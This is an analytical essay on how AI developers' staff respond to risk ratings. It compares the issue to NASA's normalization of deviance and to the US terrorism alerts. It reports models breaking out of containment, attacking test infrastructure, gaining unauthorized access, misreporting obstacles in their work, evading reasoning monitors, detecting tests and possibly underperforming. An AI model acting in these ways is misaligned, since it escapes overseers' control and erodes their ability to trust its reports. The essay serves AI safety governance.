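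## Whether developers' own staff still react

The people who build and test a model are the first to learn what it can do, and they can still delay it. In August 2026, OpenAI began stopping some of its work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, so ratings could still change what its staff did. That autumn, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters that they feared their companies' newest models.

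But a company's staff can react to startling results and still gradually accept more risk without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* popularized the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The shuttle's boosters were made of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that NASA engineers had objected to the joint years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. In January 1978 John Miller, head of the branch responsible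 for the rocket motor, warned his superior in a memo that a poor seal could lead to gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure".

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings. It was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in that kind of joint, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

Damage appeared on some later flights but not others, and Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the engineers interpreted this at the time. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they concluded that they had understood and fixed the problem. When damage exceeded the accepted range, they attributed it to unusual conditions that were unlikely to return. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

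Each safe return therefore led NASA to accept a wider range of damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, compared NASA's record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures from the design. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found that gas had got past the first ring and reached the second. They initially saw this as a strong warning, but then decided that such cold was unlikely to recur. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of this chapter of the report, so it doesn't independently confirm her account. But the 1986 commission had already found that NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the amount of damage they called acceptable.

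NASA also had a formal label for dangerous parts. In December 1982, after accepting that the second ring stopped working as a backup once pressure rose, managers moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. They later lowered the classification, and closed the problem in their tracking system a month before the *Challenger* launch. NASA also recorded why it considered each critical part an acceptable risk, so a part could have the most serious label and still fly. A High rating is similar, because OpenAI publishes it with a judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

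On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, 34 people at three sites held a conference call about the launch of *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. They knew the cold was outside all previous experience, but they had no test data on how it affected the O-rings, partly because NASA had never treated such tests as urgent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

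That night, engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly, instead of having to prove that it was safe as they normally did. Years of accepting the damage had left them without the evidence to do so.

Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that NASA had formally waived its requirements for the O-rings, so staff were not ignoring procedure. Vaughan found that they believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. They also grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Their standards drifted on ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, so a developer that halts work after one alarming result could still be letting its standards drift on less alarming ones.

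### The argument that AI companies are drifting

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers show the same pattern. They identify four mechanisms in the loss of *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They then look for signs of each mechanism in AI companies.

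| Mechanism | Historical example | Basis for the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: competition and deadlines make safety work look like an obstacle | Boeing modified the 737 to answer a rival faster than it could with a new aircraft | Competition among a few developers and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success: people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Each shuttle flight that returned made the next approval easier | Developers treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
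| Structural secrecy: the way an organization divides its work keeps safety information from the people who decide | Reactor operators handled anomalies informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Developers write, apply and enforce their own risk policies |

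The companies themselves talk about racing, which is strong evidence of production pressure. Barkett and colleagues go further and write that the burden of proof has already moved to those urging caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before OpenAI had a risk framework. Such works can't establish what happened when a team asked to delay GPT-5.6, although they can explain why companies might race.

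The other three mechanisms also rest on indirect evidence. The paper's main recent example of false assurance, the Hugging Face intrusion, showed that OpenAI's containment had failed, but not that staff had become overconfident after earlier tests went well. Resignations are weak evidence of structural secrecy, because a researcher who complains, loses the argument and leaves may have been heard. "Erosion" implies that oversight used to be stronger, but governments had little power over frontier models in 2025 and gained some in 2026. Developers do judge their own products, as Boeing did, but they have done so from the beginning.

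Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They measured nothing inside a laboratory and describe their contribution as mainly conceptual. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they note that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. A company that faced the same pressures for decades without an accident would not have appeared in the sample. They also acknowledge that an O-ring is easier to inspect than an AI model, and that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They conclude that "consistency is not proof" of drift in AI companies, because an organization learning under difficult conditions might show the same signs.

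### What would count as deviance

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated High if it has the required safeguards. A ninth such release follows the rule as much as the first, so a long run of High ratings is not in itself normalized deviance.

NASA's example shows that following procedure is not a complete defence either. Its staff departed from the original design, which allowed no erosion, and the waivers made that departure official. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to depart from the standard it set before it knew which model it would want to release. The table describes three forms this could take.

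| Possible deviance | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff waive a safeguard | Dated internal records of a model in use without a safeguard that the framework then required | The requirement did not apply to that model |
| Staff lower the standard for "sufficient" safeguards | The company approves a level of remaining risk that it had earlier rejected | New evidence showed that the earlier standard was stricter than necessary |
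| Staff reinterpret a test result to permit release | They change the pass mark or method after seeing the result, and only when the change helps the release | The test was faulty, and they would have corrected it whatever the result |

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest public case of a waived safeguard, but it depends on whether the safeguard was required. OpenAI's records of what its Safety Advisory Group recommended, and when, could show whether the company interpreted its rule the same way before the launch as it did afterward.

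A lower standard is harder to detect, because "sufficient" is a judgement. In September OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no figure for how much risk could remain. In its tests, the share of forbidden cyber requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about 4.8. If people made the same number of attempts and each success with Astra could do ten times as much damage, the remaining risk from this source would roughly double despite the better safeguard. Better refusal scores therefore don't rule out a lower standard. To check for one, an outsider would need the company's estimates of the remaining risk for both models.

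Anthropic has openly loosened one of its commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Encode's Nathan Calvin, who wrote that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned the company's unilateral promise to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on using models inside the company. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic published the new policy and argued for it, whereas Vaughan described drift that goes unnoticed. But future staff will measure their decisions against the looser text, and a release that would once have broken a promise may now comply.

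Calvin's list also includes a possible reinterpretation. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later backed away from that statement, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Calvin did not link the letter to any decision to release a model, but the first explanation resembles NASA's early ones because the company attributed the problem to particular circumstances it could fix.

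Some reinterpretations make a rating stricter. For example, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals on a biology test as correct answers. A fair count of reinterpretations would have to include such cases.

Barkett and colleagues propose using the published histories of company policies to distinguish drift from learning. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is drifting, they should follow moves by competitors, and the wording should become more permissive.

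The frequent releases of 2026 make the timing part of this test weak. OpenAI released nine flagship models in about fifteen months, roughly one every eight weeks. A policy revision on a random date would have about an even chance of falling within two weeks of one of those releases, and a better chance if other developers' launches also counted. The direction of the changes should be more informative, especially if the people classifying them did not know which company wrote each version or when.

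### What OpenAI stopped over Astra

The clearest evidence that staff still respond to ratings is OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. The next day it announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning for signs of risky action wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

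In an earlier pause, after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring. Astra was not involved in the intrusion, and OpenAI had not yet raised the possibility of a Critical rating. Counting this pause as a response to the rating would exaggerate the rating's effect.

After the two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for future versions of Astra. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. When it announced the Critical rating that day, it said only a small group of testers would initially be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI attributed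 these measures partly to the intrusion and partly to Astra's abilities, and its posts don't make clear how much each contributed.

OpenAI gave up training time while competitors were working on their own models, so this was a more substantial response than a new label on a launch document. But the company's framework also requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and it restarted the large run four days before announcing a firm Critical rating. Neither post gives the date when OpenAI had specified the required safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the restart met that condition or whether OpenAI thought the condition did not yet apply.

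OpenAI also used what it learned from the intrusion to build tests for Astra in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This looks like learning in Barkett and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI responded to new safety information with a more demanding test. A perfect score is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested, a problem that OpenAI reported more often with GPT-6.2 Astra.

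It was easy to react in August because the tier was new and OpenAI had just had the most embarrassing safety incident in its history. Vaughan notes that organizations often respond to an accident with a burst of attention that fades as daily work takes over, and that NASA's reforms after *Challenger* partly lapsed over the following years. Later Critical models are a better test of whether OpenAI's caution will last. Encouragingly, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Staff could evidently still stop a launch a month after the first Critical rating, although the reason was a result about the model's behaviour, not its tier.

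### Coxon's resignation and the Axios report

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, a week after OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

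Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had worked there for only four months, so he may have had little chance to see a standard change. His resignation is therefore good evidence that a member of staff was alarmed, but it is not evidence that Anthropic waived a safeguard.

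Some replies from inside Anthropic supported him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei defended the decision to continue, telling CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed his comments in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic*. Coxon answered that kind of reasoning by saying that a company should not join a race merely because it thinks the race is inevitable.

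*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made public safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

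In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

Anthropic's reply identifies a real weakness in keeping models inside the company, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them. But neither reply addresses the complaint that executives are out of touch, and the executives' public statements don't settle it. Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about slowing the pace. An employee could reasonably judge them by whether they delay the next model.

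The Axios report shows that serious alarm exists, but not how common it is. The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000. Even if two dozen sources had all worked there, they would have been about 0.5% of its staff.

Nolan's reporting suggests that "staff" covers people with different concerns. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and hiring many people who were never alarmed about AI risk can lower a company's average level of concern even if no one changes their mind. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its aim of showing that a careful company could succeed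 commercially.

### Whether staff respond to ratings or to the models

The employees complain about what the models do and how hard they are to control. Mills's sources described unreleased models that were difficult to contain in tests and sometimes concealed their reasoning. Coxon mentioned pressure to compete, recent cyber incidents and models that can detect when researchers are testing them. In these accounts, none of the employees cites a High or Critical rating as the reason for their fear.

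This is to be expected, because staff have experience of a model before it is rated. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra in August drew on expert assessments as well as test scores, and for the experts who made those assessments, the rating recorded a concern they already had. The rating may still be news to colleagues in other departments, and the company must act on it whether or not anyone is afraid.

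A developer could test whether employees react to a new model itself or to its risk rating by surveying them when they first use the model and again after it is rated. If concern rose at first use and barely changed after the rating, direct experience would be the more likely cause. The developer could compare these employees with colleagues who had no access to the model, since the rating might be the first those colleagues had heard of the danger. Neither company appears to have published such a survey.

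Ratings also cover only part of what employees fear. The alarm in the Axios report is largely about models that researchers struggle to contain, monitor or control, whereas OpenAI's tiers measure what a model can do. A model could therefore become harder to monitor and keep the same ratings.

### Anxious staff and normalized procedures

Alarm among employees doesn't prove that a company's procedures are working. Thiokol's engineers voiced their fears through the proper channels on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, engineers at several NASA centres saw that a large piece of foam had struck it during launch, and organized themselves to investigate. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for better images without explaining how, and the engineers could not prove the danger without those images. In both cases, employees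 were alarmed, but their organization had already classified the problem as acceptable.

Vaughan's account of NASA depends on managers who sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the 1986 commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers had convinced themselves that it was not. Feynman's comparison fits some AI developers better than it fitted NASA. Hubinger, who continues to work at Anthropic, believes that AI could kill everyone, so he has not come to see the danger as normal. He has decided that working on it is better than leaving, though Coxon, who saw much the same danger, decided that leaving was better.

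Normalization could still affect smaller, everyday matters. Coxon told Mills that models knowing they were being tested was once science fiction but was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is close to what Vaughan calls a routine signal, an anomaly so frequent that people begin to expect it. Coxon found it alarming, but a colleague who joined this year might see it as normal model behavior. After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA introduced the term "in-family" for problems within its past experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes became "in-family" and so received less attention.

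Such drift might show up in changes to a company's own risk estimates. NASA lowered the O-ring joint's classification before the *Challenger* launch, and before it lost *Columbia* it gave a major foam strike a lower status than earlier ones. Anthropic, by contrast, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in September after a series of incidents. A later reduction would be worrying if the only new evidence were a few months without incidents.

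## What can keep scrutiny going when designations are routine

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The closest public precedent for a warning that is never lowered is the Homeland Security Advisory System. The US government introduced it in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, to rate the risk of terrorism on a five-colour scale.

| Colour | Meaning | Use from 2002 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
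| Green | Low | Never used nationally |
| Blue | Guarded | Never used nationally |
| Yellow | Elevated | The national level for all but about three months |
| Orange | High | Five short national periods, the last ending in January 2004; air travel from August 2006 until the system closed |
| Red | Severe | Once, for a few days in August 2006, on flights from Britain |

The national threat level did not change in the last seven years of the US terrorism alert system. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page for November 2010 still listed the country at yellow and the airlines at orange. By then, travellers had been under an orange alert every day for more than four years, so they learned nothing from another one.

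In July 2009 the department gave a task force of officials and outside experts 60 days to review the system. According to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009), the members agreed that "at its best, there is currently indifference" to it, and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence". They proposed three levels instead of five. The blog Security Debrief reported that they also found nobody was responsible for running the system in a crisis. It said they asked for written criteria for issuing an alert and a procedure for giving the public the information behind each one.

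The system had other problems besides repetition. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) mentions earlier complaints that politicians had used the alerts for their own ends, and no large attack had followed the orange periods. It is therefore impossible to tell from the task force's verdict which problem did the most damage.

Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* observed that the public had more or less stopped paying attention to the alert level, but that the federal government could still use it to trigger procedures among police forces. A label that fails as a public warning can therefore still work as an instruction to police, who don't need to be interested in it to follow it.

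### Alerts that expire

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. The department issues an "Elevated" alert for a credible threat and an "Imminent" one if the threat is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat, what the government is doing and what people can do. It expires on a stated date unless officials renew it.

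The department issued no alerts for more than four years, not even before the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. In December 2015, two weeks after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, it added a milder category, the Bulletin, because no threat had met the threshold for either of the two existing alerts. It then issued bulletins almost continuously for several years, often publishing a new one as the last expired. It let them lapse in late 2023 and issued another in June 2025, during the conflict with Iran. By then, the department had run the system for fourteen years without issuing an Elevated or Imminent alert.

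Nobody appears to have measured whether people respond better to the new system than to the old one, and its main alerts have never been tried. The new system did end the permanent warning. An official who lowered the colour level would have taken the blame for any attack that followed, whereas an alert with an end date expires without anyone having to declare the country safe. But officials can also make a habit of renewing warnings, as the run of bulletins shows.

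### Why another tier would help only briefly

OpenAI's framework has no tier above Critical, so a future model could be far better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra and get the same rating. A new tier would solve that only temporarily. It would attract attention the first time a model reached it, as Critical did in September 2026, but other models would then catch up, as they did with Critical by November.

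A developer could keep the new tier rare by setting its threshold very high. The terrorism alerts show the drawback. Red stayed striking, but people learned nothing from it during the nine years when the level was almost always yellow or orange. More tiers would help only if developers adjusted the thresholds as the technology changed, but then a High rating in 2028 would mean something different from one in 2026.

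### Reporting what changed

A developer could instead state how a model differs from the last one with the same rating, which would tell regular readers something they don't already know. This may also slow habituation, since phone users stayed more careful when the appearance of their security warnings kept changing.

OpenAI already does some of this. It documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of writing a new card. The summary of the GPT-6.2 card compares both new models with GPT-6 Astra, not always favourably. According to the summary as Mowshowitz quotes it, the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also reports that OpenAI found them easier to jailbreak and then adjusted when they refuse dangerous requests. Mowshowitz's review, which passed quickly over the ratings, suggests that such differences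 can hold an expert's attention when labels no longer do.

A change log may not show which edits matter most for risk. The log for OpenAI's Astra card has a 29 September entry about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Running agents continuously could change the risk even though the model's rating is the same, but the entry is no more prominent than a note about updated tests.

The main extra work is running older models on new tests, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the model or the test. OpenAI did this in September, when it revised some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card.

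Change reports could become as routine as ratings. Between 7 October and 17 November OpenAI published at least four cards or addenda: an update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the Terra addendum, one for GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life-sciences research, and the GPT-6.2 card. With a document appearing every two weeks, a prominent notice for each would again lead to declining attention. It would be better to issue a notice only when a change exceeds a stated size and to record the rest in a log.

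A minimum size for announced changes can let a large increase build up without notice. Suppose a measure of dangerous ability grows by 15% from each flagship model to the next, and the developer announces only changes above 20%. None of nine successive models would need a notice, but the ninth would score about three times as high as the first (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1). NASA accepted O-ring damage in similarly small steps. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the first to receive the rating as well as with the previous model.

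Readers can also mistake "no significant change" for a finding of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that staff should treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof", and that each more capable generation needs its own evidence of safety. A full assessment is therefore still needed, and the change report should summarize it.

### An expiry date for unresolved ratings

If a rating expired on a fixed date, the developer would have to justify it again. This would make the company's staff check whether an old judgement still holds, which they may otherwise stop doing. It would also protect credibility, because repeated provisional ratings that nobody settles start to look like false alarms.

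OpenAI releases models so often that a six-month limit on an individual model's rating would rarely matter, because two or three successors would have appeared by then. A deadline would be more useful for doubts that carry over from one card to the next. OpenAI's High rating in biology, for example, has been provisional since July 2025. The company could commit to publishing, within six months, the laboratory study or harder test that would settle the question, or to explaining why it could not. It settled Astra's provisional cybersecurity rating within a month, although hacking tests are much quicker to run than laboratory studies.

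If safeguards lapsed when a rating expired, a developer could weaken its protections by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the safeguards in place and bar the developer from relying on the expired argument to release further models, so that the developer, not the public, bears the burden of any delay.

Making designations expire would take up scarce experts' time, and there is little evidence for it. The terrorism bulletins show that a warning with an end date can end, but also that officials may renew it repeatedly. Routine renewals might look like OpenAI's near-identical explanations of its biology ratings.

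Requiring new evidence each time would be one safeguard against copying. Another comes from Barkett and colleagues, who want companies to record staff's safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release. If a renewal had to include those objections and answers, a reader could see whether anyone inside the company had argued against the renewal.

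### Outside testers who can disagree in public

A developer can't easily dispel suspicion about its motives by itself, and its rivals may encourage that suspicion. Transformer quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman calling Anthropic's handling of Mythos "incredible marketing" and comparing it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100m". Five months later, OpenAI announced a Critical model. A tester with nothing to sell is better placed to persuade people who doubt both companies.

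The best evidence for outside testing came on 1 December 2026, two weeks after most launch stories had mentioned GPT-6.2's Critical rating in one line or left it out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in its research division. AISI told them only the goal. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

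Specialist sites covered the result prominently. SecurityWeek, for example, put it in the headline of *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). General newspapers also covered it, and The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that one run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

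Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reacted the same day, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organizations to reassess their risk and advised IT teams to connect less to the internet and install security fixes faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). By then, GPT-6 Astra had been rated Critical for three months.

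This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because the NCSC was already involved, having helped to review the simulated network. The test was also new and dramatic, so part of the reaction may again have been to novelty. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so readers would learn very little from another perfect score by a later model. AISI will have to keep building harder tests, because repeated results become less useful, just as repeated ratings do.

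Outside testing can also work when few people are paying attention. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone get dangerous genetic material past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the separate filters on biological content switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them before release. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have faced a barrier anyway. The model's own refusals still matter because filters can fail and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

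SecureBio received the model on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. An eighteen-day evaluation is a modest delay for a developer. But SecureBio published its account on 2 December, too late for reporters covering the launch. A one-page summary on launch day would have given them something to compare with OpenAI's own description.

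Testers still depend on developers for access. AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A tester that wants access to the next model also has a reason to be careful about what it says. Barkett and colleagues therefore want testers that do not depend on the companies they test for access or funding. If a tester publicly stated that a model belonged in a higher tier than its developer gave it, that would be a strong sign of independence.

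### Duties that begin with the rating

Automatic duties make scrutiny less dependent on people's interest in a rating, though they do not increase that interest. They therefore protect against the effects of repetition. They also protect somewhat against drift, because staff have to depart from a written rule instead of gradually changing their minds.

Other industries set risk limits in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer who finds a higher probability has to act on it, whether or not anyone else is alarmed. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates, and make it harder to decide afterwards that a risk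 was acceptable. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend that companies use these limits mainly to set thresholds for a model's abilities, and then base decisions on those abilities.

The terrorism alerts offer some support, since police procedures still followed the alert colour after the public had lost interest. Astra's Critical rating also offers some support. It led to measures such as encrypting saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), although the Hugging Face intrusion also contributed to those measures.

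Koessler and colleagues also identify the main danger, which is that a company may produce artificially low estimates to avoid what a high one would require. Let D be what the duties cost, q the chance that someone discovers a false rating, and F the penalty. Ignoring other consequences, a company gains by rating its model too low when

D > q × F

In a hypothetical case where the duties cost $50 million and cheating has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to discourage it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, although lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to a violator's losses. If outside testing raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty above $62.5 million would be enough. This example shows why automatic duties need independent testing.

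Duties can also become a formality, as NASA's did when it issued waivers of its requirements for the O-rings. Existing laws place their automatic duties on developers, so officials can ignore a rating. A legislature could require an agency to announce, within 30 days of a Critical rating, whether it will test the model and why. The agency could still decline, but it would have to say so publicly. This would add work for agencies that are already short of technical staff.

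### The GPT-6.2 rating as a short notice

The table shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designation rewritten as the kind of notice these measures would produce, using information that was public on 2 December 2026. The running times and costs are AISI's figures, as Zorz reported them.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Rating | Critical in cybersecurity. High in biological and chemical weapons. High in AI self-improvement. |
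| New since GPT-6 Astra | The self-improvement rating, a first for a model OpenAI has released. It solved AISI's hardest hacking test in a typical time of 15 hours for $168, down from 43 hours and $429. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Its biological abilities changed little. |
| Still uncertain | Whether it could defeat a network with human defenders. Whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Whether its biology scores show all that it can do. |
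| Who checked | AISI tested hacking with the safeguards off. SecureBio tested biology before release and found weak refusals in an early version, which OpenAI corrected. Neither test covered self-improvement. |
| What must happen now | OpenAI must keep the safeguards that its framework requires for a Critical model and protect the model against theft. The NCSC advises organizations to reduce what they connect to the internet and to install fixes faster. No regulator has to do anything. |

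Both Astra models are rated Critical, but the newer one did the same job in about a third of the time and at about two fifths of the cost. Someone who skipped the newer model's rating because it hadn't changed would have missed that difference.

The uncertainties matter as much as the results. AISI's network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly and worries that the model might have held back. SecureBio also found gains and losses in biology, with no clear jump in either direction.

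OpenAI could not have published this notice at launch. On 17 November, AISI's result was two weeks away and SecureBio's findings were not yet public, so the row on who had checked the model would have relied on OpenAI's own account. If OpenAI dated the notice and updated it as outside results arrived, reporters and officials would have a second reason to look at a model, at a point when they could check the company's rating against those results.
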